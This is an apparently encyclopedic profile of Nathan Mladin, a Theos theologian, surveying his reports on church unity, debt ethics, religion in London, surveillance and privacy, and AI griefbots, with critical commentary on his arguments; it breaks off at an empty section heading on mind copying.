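# Nathan Mladin: theologian and researcher on technology and AI ethics at Theos

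## Theological training and first reports at Theos, from 2016

Nathan Mladin is a theologian and Senior Researcher at Theos, a Christian think tank in London that studies the place of religion in society. His two main reports on technology are *Data and Dignity* (2023), on privacy, and *AI and the Afterlife* (2024), on the use of AI to imitate or preserve the dead. He earlier wrote about church unity, debt and the religious life of London. Praxis, an organisation for Christian entrepreneurs, lists him as a venture partner and says he also teaches ethics as a visiting lecturer at St Mellitus College in London.

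Theos publishes research, holds debates and lectures, comments in the press and briefs parliamentarians. It set out its position in the opening pages of *That they all may be one*, by Mladin, Fidler and Ryan (2017). The think tank holds to the traditional creeds, the short statements of belief that most churches share, but it belongs to no denomination and sides with no political party. The Archbishop of Canterbury and the Cardinal Archbishop of Westminster, the senior Anglican and Catholic clergy in England, supported its launch. Theos believes that no one can discuss public life from a neutral standpoint because every position rests on some ethical commitment, and it argues openly from Christian ones. Readers who don't share those commitments can still judge whether each recommendation depends on them.

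According to the funding statement in Mladin and Ridpath's *Forgive Us Our Debts* (2019), Theos took no government, corporate or denominational money and relied on donations from individuals and organisations. Particular projects had their own backers, and in one case the backer was also the subject of the research.

### Systematic theology and the doctorate

Mladin holds a master's in theology (MTh) and a PhD in systematic theology, both from Queen's University Belfast, according to a Theos biographical note that uses the older spelling of his first name, "Natan".

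The St Andrews Encyclopaedia of Theology's *Christian Theology* defines theology in the modern sense as the critical and orderly study of what Christians believe. Systematic theology studies how the main doctrines (God, creation, sin, Christ, salvation, the church, the end of history) fit together. A claim about one doctrine limits what a theologian can say about the others. For example, someone who holds that God made the material world good can't easily treat the body as a prison for the soul.

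Theological anthropology is the part of this study that asks what a human being is in relation to God. Its central text is the first chapter of Genesis, in which God makes human beings in his own image, and many Christians base the equal worth of all people on that passage. Genesis doesn't define the image. Some theologians have located it in reason, some in the task of looking after the earth, and others in relationship with God and with other people. If the image lies in reason, a person with severe dementia seems to have less of it, but nobody can lose it by losing an ability if it lies in a relationship that God establishes. Mladin's idea of dignity is relational.

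Mladin's doctorate appears to have been on providence, the doctrine of how God sustains and directs the world. In his review of *Theatrical Theology. Explorations in Performing the Faith*, which he signed from Union Theological College in Belfast, he described himself as completing a thesis titled "A theatrical exploration of providence".

In their introduction to *Theatrical Theology*, the book Mladin reviewed, the editors Wesley Vander Lugt and Trevor Hart present the world as a theatre that God both built and performs in, above all by becoming human as Jesus. Theologians therefore have a part in the drama they study. One can see why this would attract a student of providence. If God directs everything, it is hard to say what human beings contribute, or who is to blame for evil. The theatre offers a way to think about this, because a director shapes the performance but the actors still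 have to give it.

Mladin's review discusses an essay by Timothy Gorringe that develops this analogy from the work of the British director Peter Brook. Mladin found the proposal fresh but wanted closer attention to how the Bible describes God's action, and he thought a sustained treatment of providence in theatrical terms was "still sorely needed". His own thesis presumably attempted one. He also endorsed the editors' view that theology aims at participation and not just understanding. His Theos reports also discuss participation, but in the more earthly sense of poor or marginal people being able to take part in a shared life.

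He joined Theos in 2016, according to the author note on a piece he co-wrote with Spencer and Rich. His published biographies don't explain why he moved from academic theology to a think tank. By October 2017 he was Relationship Manager and Researcher, and he later became a Senior Researcher while remaining Relationship Manager. His early work included a chapter on Václav Havel, the Czech playwright and dissident who became president, for a Theos book about the faith of political leaders.

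### Church unity

Mladin's 2017 report with Rachel Fidler and Ben Ryan is about ecumenism, the effort to heal divisions between churches. Its case study is Churches Together in England (CTE), the country's main ecumenical body. CTE's board decided to fund the research, as its then General Secretary, David Cornick, wrote in CTE's *Theos report on CTE*. CTE began in 1990 with 16 member churches and had 44 by 2017. Under the older arrangement, a council spoke for the churches and made recommendations that they often ignored. CTE instead leaves the initiative to the churches and helps them cooperate.

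Mladin and colleagues carried out 63 interviews between September 2016 and June 2017, mostly with representatives of the member churches, and collected 44 questionnaires at two meetings in March 2017. They asked respondents which visions of ecumenism they shared, allowing more than one answer. Sixty per cent chose cooperation between local churches, 58% chose speaking with one voice on international issues, and only 38% chose the older ideal of visible unity through theological conversation. When asked what Churches Together in England should do if it could do only one thing, 61% chose brokering relationships and 11% chose advocacy.

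That is about 27 of the 44 respondents compared with five, and all of them had come to a meeting that the organisation convened. The figures show what committed members value but are weak evidence about English Christians in general. Mladin and his co-authors describe their data as mainly perceptions and opinions.

The numbers reflect two theological ways of understanding unity. One treats it as a gift, in that Christ has already made the churches one and their job is to show it. The other treats it as a calling that churches must still fulfil, traditionally by settling their differences over doctrine and church government. Most interviewees leaned towards unity as a gift, and many were tired of formal dialogue. The three authors insist that the two belong together. In *After the Reformation*, which he wrote alone, Mladin (2017) was warmer about the trend and welcomed a shift from face-to-face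 dialogue to side-by-side action.

This has a drawback that Mladin perhaps passes over too quickly. Churches can run a food bank together for years without coming any closer to agreement on the questions that divide them, and in the interviews liberal Protestant and theologically conservative churches did not agree on sexuality and gay marriage. He did tell Premier Christian News that the differences "remain significant" and that churches were not sweeping them aside.

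The report is fairly blunt, even though its subject, Churches Together in England, paid for it. Interviewees could not say clearly what the organisation was for, and the authors traced its other weaknesses to that, including a low public profile, confusion over funding and a shortage of young people. They told it to clarify its vision "as a matter of urgency", preferably around mission, in which they include social action and the pursuit of justice as well as evangelism. They also advised it to keep brokering relationships and to work out which public issues the churches could speak on together. Mladin's church research also includes *The United Reformed Church: A Paradoxical Church at a Crossroads*, a study of a single denomination.

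### Debt as a relationship

*Forgive Us Our Debts* turns the stress on relationships into an ethical test. Mladin's co-author, Barbara Ridpath, had spent most of her career in finance and had recently directed St Paul's Institute, the part of St Paul's Cathedral that works on financial ethics. Their year-long project included two roundtables with debt advisers, academics, industry experts and public bodies. Ridpath wrote the opening chapter on debt in the UK, where more than 16 million people had less than £100 in savings and personal debt had reached about 90% of GDP. Mladin wrote the second chapter, on Christian thought, and they wrote the third together.

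His chapter explains why Christians long condemned interest and why they later accepted some of it. In ancient Israel, people borrowed when crops failed or animals fell sick. Interest on such a loan turned a neighbour's misfortune into profit, so biblical law forbade it within the community. The Council of Nicaea condemned the practice among clergy in 325, and a later council extended the ban to the laity. Medieval theologians then began to separate loans for survival from loans for trade. They allowed a lender who could have put the money to productive use to charge for what he gave up by lending it, which economists now call opportunity cost. The Reformer John Calvin also accepted interest, but only where it served the common good and not on loans to the poor. Mladin concludes that the principle behind the rules, that economic relations are subordinate to social ones, held even as the rules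 changed.

He is cautious about applying this history to modern debt, because the "debts" of the Lord's Prayer are partly sins and first-century Palestine had nothing like modern banks or national debts. He cites the economist John E. Anderson, who argues that forcing banks to forgive commercial loans would hurt the poor along with everyone else. Mladin and Ridpath reject wholesale debt cancellation as impractical and unjust.

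Mladin compares three modern theologies of debt. Writers at the Jubilee Centre in Cambridge oppose interest altogether. Kathryn Tanner, a theologian at Yale, builds her economics on unconditional giving. Luke Bretherton of Duke University thinks that debt can express mutual obligation or domination, depending on its terms and purpose. The report's own position is closest to Bretherton's. It includes what Mladin calls a relational anthropology, in which relationships with God, nature and one another make human beings what they are. He writes that people bear the image of God and so have "inherent dignity and worth", which rules out treating them as resources for someone else's gain. Mladin was thus already applying theological anthropology to an economic question in 2019.

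From these premises Mladin and Ridpath derive six conditions under which debt can be just:

- Lender and borrower both benefit.
- They share the costs and risks fairly.
- The debt strengthens relationships, including those with third parties, and does not corrode them.
- It helps people take part in a common life.
- It does not overburden future generations.
- It rests on responsible care for the physical world.

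A secular economist could easily accept the first two. The third and fourth are harder to measure, and the list doesn't rank the conditions for cases where they conflict. A costly loan to someone no other lender will accept may let her keep her home but leave her with nearly all the risk. For public debt, the report does offer a way to resolve such conflicts: a government may borrow for things like health, education and infrastructure, because future taxpayers benefit from them too.

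Mladin and Ridpath's best example, about consent, is a single mother on a zero-hours contract who can't make ends meet and goes to a payday lender's website. They conclude that she borrows under duress, although nobody forces her and the contract is legal. The usual defence of such contracts assumes two equal parties who both understand the terms and could walk away, and she can't walk away. This argument is more useful in a policy debate than much of the biblical material because it doesn't depend on Christian premises.

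Technology is a minor topic in the report. Mladin and Ridpath wrote that local bankers once talked to borrowers, but now one algorithm produces a credit score and another, at the bank, uses it to decide on the loan. They expected AI to weaken the relationship between lender and borrower further. They also feared that lenders would use personal data to set individual interest rates to the borrower's disadvantage. These worries conflict, because Mladin and Ridpath wanted lenders to know more about a borrower than her credit score but feared what lenders might do with the knowledge. They conceded that anonymous lending makes discrimination harder, and that most people struggled to get credit at all in the days of the local banker. Whether lenders' knowledge of borrowers is good or bad presumably depends on who controls it and for what purpose, which is close to the question Mladin took up when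 he turned to privacy.

Mladin and Ridpath want budgeting and interest calculations in the national curriculum, loan contracts that borrowers can understand, less stigma around bankruptcy, and an end to the tax advantage that companies get from borrowing instead of issuing shares. They also suggest restricting advertisements for credit cards and payday loans, and they ask regulators to consider a legal ceiling on interest. Lord Griffiths of Fforestfach, who commended the report, predicted that some readers would "certainly disagree" with its proposals. The ceiling is likely to be disputed because it would protect people from ruinous loans but might also leave the riskiest borrowers with no legal lender. Mladin and Ridpath acknowledge that for some people the ability to borrow is a matter of life and death.

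### Religion in London

Mladin (2020) introduced his next report by describing a tube advertisement that listed London's attractions, from shopping to Parliament, but did not mention God. Bickley and Mladin (2020) asked in *Religious London* how religious the city is, whether its religious residents hold different values, and how public bodies deal with them. The Mercers' Company, one of the City of London's old trade guilds, supported the research.

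The polling firm Savanta ComRes surveyed 2,023 British adults and 1,005 Londoners online in January 2020. To compare London with the rest of Britain, the authors removed the 284 Londoners from the British sample, leaving 1,739 people. The table gives the main results. Its figures on same-sex relationships and assisted suicide are as reported by The Independent.

| | London | Rest of Britain |
|---|---|---|
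| Identify as religious | 62% | 53% |
| Christians who attend a service at least monthly | 38% | 17% |
| Christians who attend and pray regularly | 30% | 13% |
| Say sex before marriage is always or mostly wrong | 17% | 7% |
| Say same-sex relationships are at least sometimes wrong | 29% | 23% |
| Say assisted suicide is at least sometimes wrong | 38% | 27% |

The executive summary gives the Anglican share as 33% of Londoners and 55% of people elsewhere. These are almost certainly shares of Christians, not of the whole population, since only 53% of people outside London identify as religious at all.

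Bickley and Mladin think that immigration and diaspora communities probably explain London's difference. This also helps explain the answers to the moral questions. Londoners are more than twice as likely as other Britons to condemn sex before marriage, though more than four in five don't. In her foreword, Elizabeth Oldfield, then director of Theos, described a city that is liberal on many social values but has "substantial and intense pockets of traditionalism", which is more accurate than simply calling London conservative.

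Religious Londoners also seem more active in civic life. Among regular attenders at services of any religion, 63% said they were likely to volunteer, against 37% of people who never attend. These figures measure intentions, which people tend to overstate. The report's summary describes religion in London as becoming more visible, and a commentator in SettimanaNews' *London and religion* asked in what sense it is visible. The question is fair, because what people tell a pollster about prayer is not the same as a public presence, and a survey from a single month can't show a change by itself.

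The report also draws on interviews with 35 people in four boroughs, including religious leaders and representatives of local government, the police, schools and health services. Where public bodies and faith groups worked well together, it was again usually because particular leaders knew each other. Without such relationships, interviewees said, the authorities came to faith groups in an emergency, such as a terrorist attack or spending cuts, and treated them as tools. Many new congregations operated outside any formal network, and the newer black-majority churches in particular had trouble finding places to worship.

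An arrangement that depends on two people knowing each other is likely to lapse when one of them changes jobs, so most of the recommendations are for more durable arrangements. Bickley and Mladin want religious communities to build networks that bring in newer groups, and boroughs to include space for faith communities in their local plans. They also suggest that public bodies place officers inside key faith institutions to learn how they work, and consider the Faith Covenant, a framework for cooperation from a parliamentary group on faith and society.

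## Surveillance, privacy and human dignity, 2020 to 2023

In October 2020 Mladin and the theologian Stephen Williams published "Surveillance capitalism, autonomy, and the death of privacy" on the Theos website. Shoshana Zuboff, an emerita professor at Harvard, uses "surveillance capitalism" to mean the business of harvesting personal data and selling predictions of what people will do. She defends privacy largely for the sake of individual autonomy. In *Data and Dignity* (2023) Mladin described the essay as a detailed argument against turning autonomy into "a governing value", and he based the report on the same objection.

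He also wrote on surveillance and privacy in Wyatt and Williams's *The Robot Will See You Now* (2021), a collection on Christianity and AI. His author note in *Defending Privacy*, AI and Faith's reprint of one of his articles, mentions the contribution but no co-author, so Williams may have only edited it.

*The Social Dilemma and the human question* (2020), published two weeks before the October essay, gave one reason for distrusting the ideal of autonomy. Mladin was reviewing a Netflix documentary in which former tech executives explain how social networks hold people's attention, and he wondered why most people he talked to were so resigned to this. He put it down partly to ignorance, convenience and the companies' efforts to distract the public. But he thought the deeper cause was a picture of human beings as "brains on a stick", fully rational and firmly in control. People who see themselves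 this way are easier to manipulate because they don't believe that an app could do it.

That is plausible as psychology, but it shows that people are less autonomous than they think, not that autonomy matters less. Zuboff could accept all of it and conclude that autonomy needs more protection.

Mladin also wrote in the review that people worry about a "Terminator-like AI" that will one day overwhelm human strengths, while algorithms are already overwhelming human weaknesses. *Data and Dignity* mentions artificial general intelligence, which he defines as a hypothetical point at which computers radically exceed human abilities, though many researchers use the term for machines that merely match people at most tasks. He set that topic aside to discuss the machine learning that shops, banks and police forces already used. This kept the report grounded in evidence, but it came out in January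 2023, less than two months after ChatGPT, and has nothing on general-purpose chatbots.

### The surveillance system

Mladin prefers "surveillance system" to Zuboff's term because governments also collect and buy data, and because algorithms do their work in schools, hospitals and police stations as well as in markets. He divides the system into six steps. Suppose that a woman who is short of money looks at a payday lender's website:

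1. Tracking: a piece of code on the page, such as Meta Pixel, sends a record of her visit to Meta, the owner of Facebook.
2. Aggregation: Meta adds the visit to its data on her and on billions of other people.
3. Analysis: machine learning models search the combined data for patterns, such as what people tend to do before they miss a payment.
4. Prediction: her record fits one of these patterns, so a model rates her as likely to be in financial trouble.
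5. Sale: a company sells the prediction, or the chance to reach people like her, to lenders, insurers or employers.
6. Targeting: a lender shows her an advertisement for an expensive loan, or a bank turns down her application for a cheap one.

She has told nobody that she is short of money, and the prediction rests mostly on what other people did.

The fifth step covers both data brokers, which sell profiles of people, and Meta and Google, which mostly sell advertisers access to people who match a description and keep the data themselves. A law against trading in profiles would restrict the brokers but leave much of the advertising business untouched.

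The data broker Acxiom offered up to 3,000 attributes on 700 million people in 2017, and 10,000 attributes on 2.5 billion a year later. Mladin also cites research in which 68 Facebook "Likes", on any subject, were enough to predict a person's sexual orientation or drinking. Such predictions are accurate enough for advertising but not for a court, because they hold on average and can easily be wrong about one individual.

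Mladin is careful about how he describes the way companies get people's data. Saying that people "donate" or "trade" their data assumes that they understand the deal. Zuboff's word, "extraction", implies that they are passive, though many know roughly what is going on and like having free services such as maps. Mladin suggests that people casually acquiesce and that companies also manipulate them into taking part. This description is less catchy but probably more accurate, and it fits his later claim that human freedom is limited but real.

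### Social media, facial recognition and policing

Social media companies earn money from advertisements, so they want people to keep scrolling. Their designers borrowed from gambling, so pulling down a feed to refresh it works like a slot machine, with unpredictable rewards. Mladin connects this business model with teenage depression, misinformation and political polarisation.

His evidence for these connections varies in strength. Some of the best comes from a Facebook task force, which found in 2017 that the pursuit of engagement went with greater polarisation. The company rejected the task force's proposed fixes as "antigrowth" and dissolved it. On teenagers, he relies on the psychologists Jean Twenge and Jonathan Haidt, who point to a marked rise in depression after 2010, particularly among girls. The timing fits the spread of social media but can't by itself show that social media caused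 the rise. He also cites an MIT study in which Twitter users were 70% more likely to retweet false stories than true ones. The researchers excluded bots and attributed the result to people's liking for novelty, which would presumably help false stories spread even on a platform without targeted advertising.

Mladin distinguishes facial recognition on a phone, which checks the owner's face against a template stored on the device, from police systems that compare a stranger's face with millions of images. Misidentification disproportionately affects people of colour and can lead to the arrest of innocent people. Better software might fix that, but it would make it even harder to go unrecognised in a crowd, which also worries him. Hackers used the app FindFace to identify Russian women who had appeared in pornography, and the women suffered because the matches were correct. Clearview AI gave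 free trials of its software to more than 7,000 people at over 1,800 American public agencies, without contracts or public oversight.

Predictive policing uses crime records to forecast where crimes will happen or who will commit them. The records partly reflect where the police have looked before, so the forecasts tend to send officers back to the same places. Amsterdam ranked 400 young people by their supposed likelihood of offending, and the list included many from deprived neighbourhoods who had committed no offence. Mladin calls this fatalism because it treats the future as a repeat of the past. He thinks that holding people's failures over them indefinitely violates their dignity.

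That objection applies more to what the authorities do with a forecast than to the forecast itself. A city could use the same list to offer tutoring or jobs, and it would be odd to call that fatalism. The young people would still have a fair complaint if they couldn't see or challenge their scores.

### From control to dignity

In his fourth chapter Mladin asks what privacy is. He takes four common meanings from a white paper on privacy technology:

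- Control: people decide who collects information about them, and on what terms.
- Obscurity: information is fairly safe when it is hard to find or understand.
- Trust: people disclose things within relationships, and whoever receives the information owes them honesty and discretion.
- Fitness to context: what others may know depends on the setting, so a patient can tell her doctor things that her employer has no business knowing. Mladin prints this as "conceptual integrity", apparently a slip for "contextual integrity", the term of Helen Nissenbaum, whom he cites.

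Privacy is most often understood as control over personal information, but Mladin thinks this fails in practice because people never decide to release most of their data. Few people think of the number of tabs they have open, or how long they hover over a picture, as information about themselves. Companies can also influence the decisions people do make. The legal scholar Ari Waldman found that people are more willing to disclose information on websites they feel good about, and designers can create that feeling.

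Mladin also objects on moral grounds. If privacy means control, people who lose control of their data seem to have themselves to blame, although nobody could really control all of it. In his words, this view of privacy "overwhelms agency as it tries to uphold it". His first chapter contains what may be an even better argument. Predictions about a person rest mostly on other people's data, so even if a woman deleted everything about herself, lenders would still judge her by her resemblance to others.

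Some defend privacy as a protection of human dignity. Mladin agrees but takes up a challenge from the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who says that this defence explains little until someone explains dignity. In an interview that Mladin quotes, John Tasioulas, director of the Institute for Ethics in AI at Oxford, identified dignity with the ability "to engage in rational self-determination". Infants don't yet have this ability, and people in deep comas or with severe mental disabilities may not have it. Mladin assumes that they have the same dignity as everyone else. If so, dignity must rest on something other than that ability.

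As in his work on debt, Mladin grounds human dignity in God. He holds that all human beings bear God's image and stand in relation to God, whether they acknowledge it or not. He says dignity consists in being the kind of creature that humans are, and he describes humans as relational, agential (able to act for themselves) and embodied.

He derives the first of these from the Trinity, the Christian belief that God is three persons in relationship. If relationships make people what they are, then people want privacy mostly for the sake of intimacy. Mladin's example is the home. People value a home because they can raise a family and have friends to stay there, whereas a locked room would only keep strangers out. So Meta turns people's relationships, as well as their data, into money.

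This account of privacy captures something that talk of data rights leaves out, but it fits some cases badly. A woman hiding from a violent husband wants privacy in order to escape a relationship. Mladin allows that people sometimes need shielding from the world, but for her that protection is the whole purpose of privacy, and control and obscurity describe it better than intimacy does.

Mladin defines agency as the capacity to think, feel and act without coercion or unwanted interference. He adds a theological standard that, just as God's actions always match who God is, people should be able to give a truthful account of what they do. Someone who picks up her phone to check the time and puts it down forty minutes later can give little account of what she did. Designs that encourage this, or cookie notices that nudge visitors towards the most tracking, therefore weaken part of what makes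 people human. He also warns against describing users as helpless, since that denies their agency too.

Embodiment means that the body and its limits are part of the person. People get tired, crave approval and have limited attention, and a company that builds its product around these weaknesses exploits what it ought to respect. In *Defending Privacy* (2023), his short summary of the report, Mladin says that the system treats people as "digital livestock". In the report he goes further, saying that people should resist full immersion in virtual worlds because it is contrary to their nature. The argument doesn't really support this, since a housebound man who meets his friends in a virtual room still has a body, and he has more company than before.

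Mladin concludes from this that protecting privacy is a form of love of neighbour. One person's data helps train systems used to judge other people, and the consequences fall hardest on those with the least power. For example, a healthy customer who shares her fitness data with an insurer may help it identify less healthy customers and charge them more. He admits that such effects are hard to trace.

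Love of neighbour can also be a reason to disclose personal data. People help others when they let researchers use their medical records or report their contacts during an epidemic. Mladin's principle that people should consider others when they share data therefore doesn't settle whether they should share it.

### Whether the argument needs God

Mladin writes openly as a Christian. He expects his view of human beings to overlap with other religious and non-religious views, and he invites readers to find the overlap. Much of it is easy to find, since an atheist can agree that humans are social animals with bodies and some power to choose, and can condemn addictive design because it harms and manipulates people. Countries have likewise long signed declarations of human rights without agreeing on why humans have those rights.

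Overlap on these points doesn't provide a ground for equal worth, however. Mladin needs a relation that every human being has and can't lose. Human relationships don't qualify, because some people have nobody who cares about them. If God exists and relates to everyone, that relation qualifies, but a reader who doesn't believe in God needs another ground. She might say that whatever can suffer has moral claims, though this includes many animals and may exclude people in the deepest comas. Or she might say that dignity belongs to every member of a species whose typical adults can reason, but then she has to explain why membership matters so much. These are respectable positions, but Mladin doesn't discuss them, so his expectation of overlap only partly answers the objection.

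This hardly matters for most of the practices he criticises, because the secular case against them is strong enough. It matters more when the person under surveillance can't object. Suppose a care home streams video of a resident with profound lifelong disabilities to amuse its staff, and the resident will never know. It is hard to explain what is wrong with that using a theory based on choice, but Mladin can say that it degrades someone of equal worth.

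Mladin makes this harder for himself in a footnote on agency. He has said that dignity consists partly in being agential, so he needs to include people who can't act. He therefore writes that a person's capacity should be judged by their own condition, and that in some cases "sheer presence", meaning embodied presence, counts as an expression of agency. The motive is humane, but the word loses its usual meaning. A person in a deep coma is present without thinking or doing anything, so agency in this sense can't be the capacity to think, feel and act. Mladin also complains that social networks erode agency, but they couldn't erode it in this sense, because a compulsive scroller is as present as anyone else.

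Mladin didn't need the footnote, because he had already grounded dignity in relation to God, which doesn't depend on a person's abilities. He could have said that agency deserves protection wherever people have it, and that people without it have no less worth. His other phrase, "agency or the potential for it", covers infants but not someone in an irreversible coma.

### Replies from the defenders of autonomy

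Defenders of autonomy can reply that Mladin has kept most of the idea under another name. In his conclusion he describes agency as the capacity to think, feel and act "in a self-directed way", which is close to what many philosophers mean by personal autonomy. He distinguishes this from the supposed freedom of individuals to choose their own moral values, which he says Zuboff leans towards. But people can object to manipulation without believing that individuals invent their own morality. The philosophical tradition of autonomy doesn't require that belief either. Kant, its most important figure, thought that autonomous people bind themselves to a moral law that holds for everyone.

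They can also reject the charge of individualism. In an opinion article, Zuboff wrote that "privacy is public", a collective good that can't be separated from autonomy and self-determination. One person's self-government may depend on laws and institutions that protect everybody's. *Autonomy, Agency, and Responsibility*, a chapter of the 2021 book *Algorithms and Autonomy*, argues that we can't understand why algorithms matter morally without seeing how they affect people's autonomy. The objection to Tasioulas works only if autonomy is supposed to ground all human worth. Someone can hold that manipulation wrongs adults by violating their autonomy, and that infants matter for other reasons.

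Mladin's argument does succeed against the narrower practice of protecting privacy by asking each person to read a notice and click "accept". The failure of that practice gives someone who believes in autonomy good reason to want different laws, but little reason to replace autonomy with another value.

### Remedies and regulation

Mladin advises individuals to reject default settings, use privacy-conscious services such as DuckDuckGo and ProtonMail, and feed trackers misleading data. This advice conflicts with his complaint that the control view leaves too much to the individual, because changing the settings on every device is the sort of chore he had in mind. His proposals for governments and companies are more promising. He wants regulators and researchers to have access to data and algorithms, including proprietary ones, and he says that a ban on all commercial use of personal data deserves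 serious consideration, though he concedes that it has little support. For social media, he favours design changes, such as removing the share button once a post has been passed on twice, over more censorship. Removing the button would slow rumours without anyone having to decide what is true.

He took the subject to a wider audience with *Can Sir Tim Berners-Lee save our privacy?* in The Spectator, noting that governments on both sides of the Atlantic were trying to rein in the large technology companies. When *Data and Dignity* appeared, Britain's Online Safety Bill was still before Parliament and the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act was only a proposal. The bill became law in October 2023, and the communications regulator Ofcom enforces it. The AI Act followed in 2024, and since August 2026 it has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their market access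 and fine their providers (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models...*, August 2026).

Mladin welcomed such laws but expected technology to outrun them, so he also called for businesses to design products around human wellbeing. He thinks even good products and good laws together would not be enough. Believing otherwise is an example of what he calls the technosolutionist fallacy, the belief that the right technical or administrative fix can solve every social ill. Polarisation, for instance, has many causes besides badly designed platforms. He recommends friendship across ethnic, religious and political divides, and membership of communities that meet in person and practise hospitality. He offers no evidence of how much these reduce polarisation, and they would do little for a young man on a police list. But they do address the loneliness and craving for recognition that he says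 help to keep people on the platforms.

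## Griefbots, mind uploading and his work on AI since 2023

After his work on privacy, Mladin studied death and grief. *Love, Grief, and Hope* (Pennington and Mladin, 2023), published in November 2023, reports the results of a YouGov poll of 2,569 UK adults, conducted for Theos between 19 and 21 July that year. The Fetzer Institute funded the work. Only 47% of respondents wanted a funeral, the finding that The Times reported, according to Theos (2023). Madeleine Pennington, the lead author, and Mladin argue that as fewer people belong to a religion, the market has more influence over how people grieve. One chapter discusses griefbots, which companies have begun to sell. These are chatbots and avatars built from a dead person's data to imitate that person.

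Few respondents seemed to want a griefbot. When YouGov asked whom they would turn to for emotional support after a death, allowing up to three answers, only 1% chose an AI-powered grief counsellor. Two thirds (67%) rejected the idea of making a digital version of themselves to live on after they died, and 11% liked it. Women were more likely than men to reject it (72% to 61%). Respondents were slightly more open to simulations of other people. Asked whether interacting with a digital version of a dead loved one would comfort them, 62% disagreed, 14% agreed, 11% were neutral and 13% didn't know.

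Mladin (2024), in *AI and the Afterlife*, adds up the last three figures and concludes that 38% would consider talking to a simulation of someone who has died, or might be won over to the idea. But 38% is the share who didn't say no. Only 14%, or about 360 people, said yes, and those who didn't know whether a griefbot would comfort them haven't said they would try one. The question was also about comfort, not use, and someone might expect a griefbot to be comforting and avoid it for that very reason. The share open to the idea could also rise above 38%, since Mladin thinks that people who recoil now may come round as the simulations improve.

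Among people aged 18 to 24, 21% expected to find such a simulation comforting, compared with 10% of those aged 55 and over. The claim in the executive summary that openness "rises with age" is the wrong way round. Pennington and Mladin admit that a single survey can't show whether today's young people will stay open to the idea as they get older.

### Memorials and simulations

*AI and the Afterlife*, published on 15 February 2024, describes a varied set of products. HereAfter AI interviews people while they are alive and stores their stories, which relatives can later hear by chatting with a virtual version of the person. Its founder, James Vlahos, restricts it to what the person supplied, because he thinks invented answers could be "a horrible and deceptive experience" for the family. In South Korea, technologists built a virtual reality avatar of a dead seven-year-old, Na-yeon, for her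 mother to meet. The avatar asked her mother, "Where have you been?" Chinese funeral operators reportedly charge more than $7,268 to make a digital likeness of the deceased.

Mladin partly agrees with defenders of these products, who see them as only the latest way to remember someone, like a lock of hair or a teddy bear sewn from a dead child's clothes. But he thinks that an avatar that answers questions, unlike a lock of hair, blurs the difference between the person and the reminder. He therefore accepts digital memorials if the makers obtain the data ethically and with informed consent, and design the product to prevent manipulation and deception. He calls simulations without these safeguards "intrinsically manipulative" and expects them to prolong grief.

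It isn't clear whether, on this view, a highly realistic simulation would be acceptable if it had the dead man's consent and a plain label. It would have the safeguards, but the report's opening summary identifies realism and interaction as the danger. Mladin has been stricter elsewhere. *Is Digital Resurrection Possible?* (Mladin, 2024) calls realistic simulations "deepfakes of the deceased". In Premier Christian News' *New report warns Christians against falling into the trap of griefbots*, he describes bots that talk back as "intrinsically deceptive" and advises Christians to avoid them. But HereAfter's bots also talk back, and he seems to approve of Vlahos's caution.

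It may be better to draw the line where Vlahos himself does, between playing back what a father said, which is remembering him, and having a program make up what he would have said, which is not. This rule doesn't depend on how lifelike the voice is, and a regulator could check whether a program follows it.

Consent protects the person whose data a company uses to make a griefbot, but it doesn't help a widow who can't stop talking to the bot. People can also be pressured into consenting. Mladin imagines a firm that requires departing employees to leave behind an avatar of themselves. An employee who needs a good reference has about as little freedom to refuse as the payday borrower in his report on debt.

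Mladin discusses a proposal by Floridi and the ethicist Carl Öhman that companies treat digital remains somewhat as museums treat human remains, and not merely as a means to profit. He likes the motive but doubts that an angry text message deserves the respect due to a corpse, because people's data "are not us". This fits his emphasis on the body. But a company could still have a duty not to exploit a dead woman's letters, even though the letters aren't her.

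### The evidence on harm

Mladin offers little evidence on whether griefbots hurt people. He quotes Kirsten Smith, a clinical researcher at Oxford, who told Euronews that several studies link "proximity seeking", or trying to restore closeness with the dead person, to poorer mental health. But people who are grieving badly may well seek closeness more, so the link doesn't show that seeking it harms them. Smith also thought proximity seeking might keep people from accepting the death or forming new relationships. Mladin allows that brief, limited use of griefbots may help some mourners.

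In 2023 he and Pennington said that griefbots were not yet commercially mainstream, but that is less certain now. The Week's *AI griefbots create a computerized afterlife* quotes Nature's count of more than half a dozen ready-made platforms, whose developers claim millions of users. Developers have an interest in reporting a large number, but even a fraction of it would be a real market.

Some of those users don't seem to be deceived. In the University of Georgia's *AI Chatbots Let People Keep Dead Loved Ones Alive. Should They?*, a man called Anthony, who uses a chatbot as a memorial companion for his dead cousin, says, "I'm just talking to a character." Mladin has an answer in the story of ELIZA, the first chatbot. Its inventor, Joseph Weizenbaum, found that people asked to be left alone with a very simple program and told it their secrets. People can know what a machine is and still respond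 to it as if it understood them. But if Anthony knows what he is talking to, Mladin's other worry, dependence, describes the risk better than "deception" does.

A different example supports Mladin's view. In Scientific American's *Can Digital Ghosts Help Us Heal?* (2025), the writer asked a simulation of a father twelve years dead how his existence was. It replied that he was "no longer bound by the limitations of my physical body" or by Parkinson's disease. The program made this up, since no letter or recording could have described what it is like to be dead. A mourner who half believed the reply would take false comfort from it.

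The academic work so far doesn't settle the matter. In *Can you really talk to the dead using AI?*, Nieto McAvoy (2025) describes how she and her colleagues tested "deathbots" using digital versions of themselves. This is a sensible way to learn how the products behave, but it doesn't show how they affect people who are grieving. *On Grief and Griefbots* uses philosophy and neuroscience to examine whether griefbots help with grief or complicate it. Testing Mladin's claim would require a trial that follows bereaved people with and without a griefbot for a year or more.

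### Whether a simulation can love

Mladin would also object to griefbots even if they did mourners no measurable harm, because he writes that simulations are "constitutionally incapable of love". In his view, loving someone means showing up for them physically, through care, generosity and even sacrifice. A simulation has neither a body nor a soul, so it can't give the love it seems to promise.

Physical presence is too strict a test of love. A mother who rings her son every week from another continent loves him, and Christians believe that God loved Israel long before he took a human body in Jesus. Generosity and sacrifice are more promising tests. Unlike the mother, who gives up her evening to call, a griefbot gives up nothing and is available at any hour.

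A simpler argument would be enough. Even if a future chatbot really could care about its users, it couldn't give the mourner the care they want, which is their dead father's. This argument doesn't depend on a theory of machine minds, and an atheist could accept it.

Mladin doubts that such arguments will decide what people do. He writes that if he could consult a convincing enough version of his own father at a critical time, he "may not care" that it wasn't really his father.

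### Copying a mind

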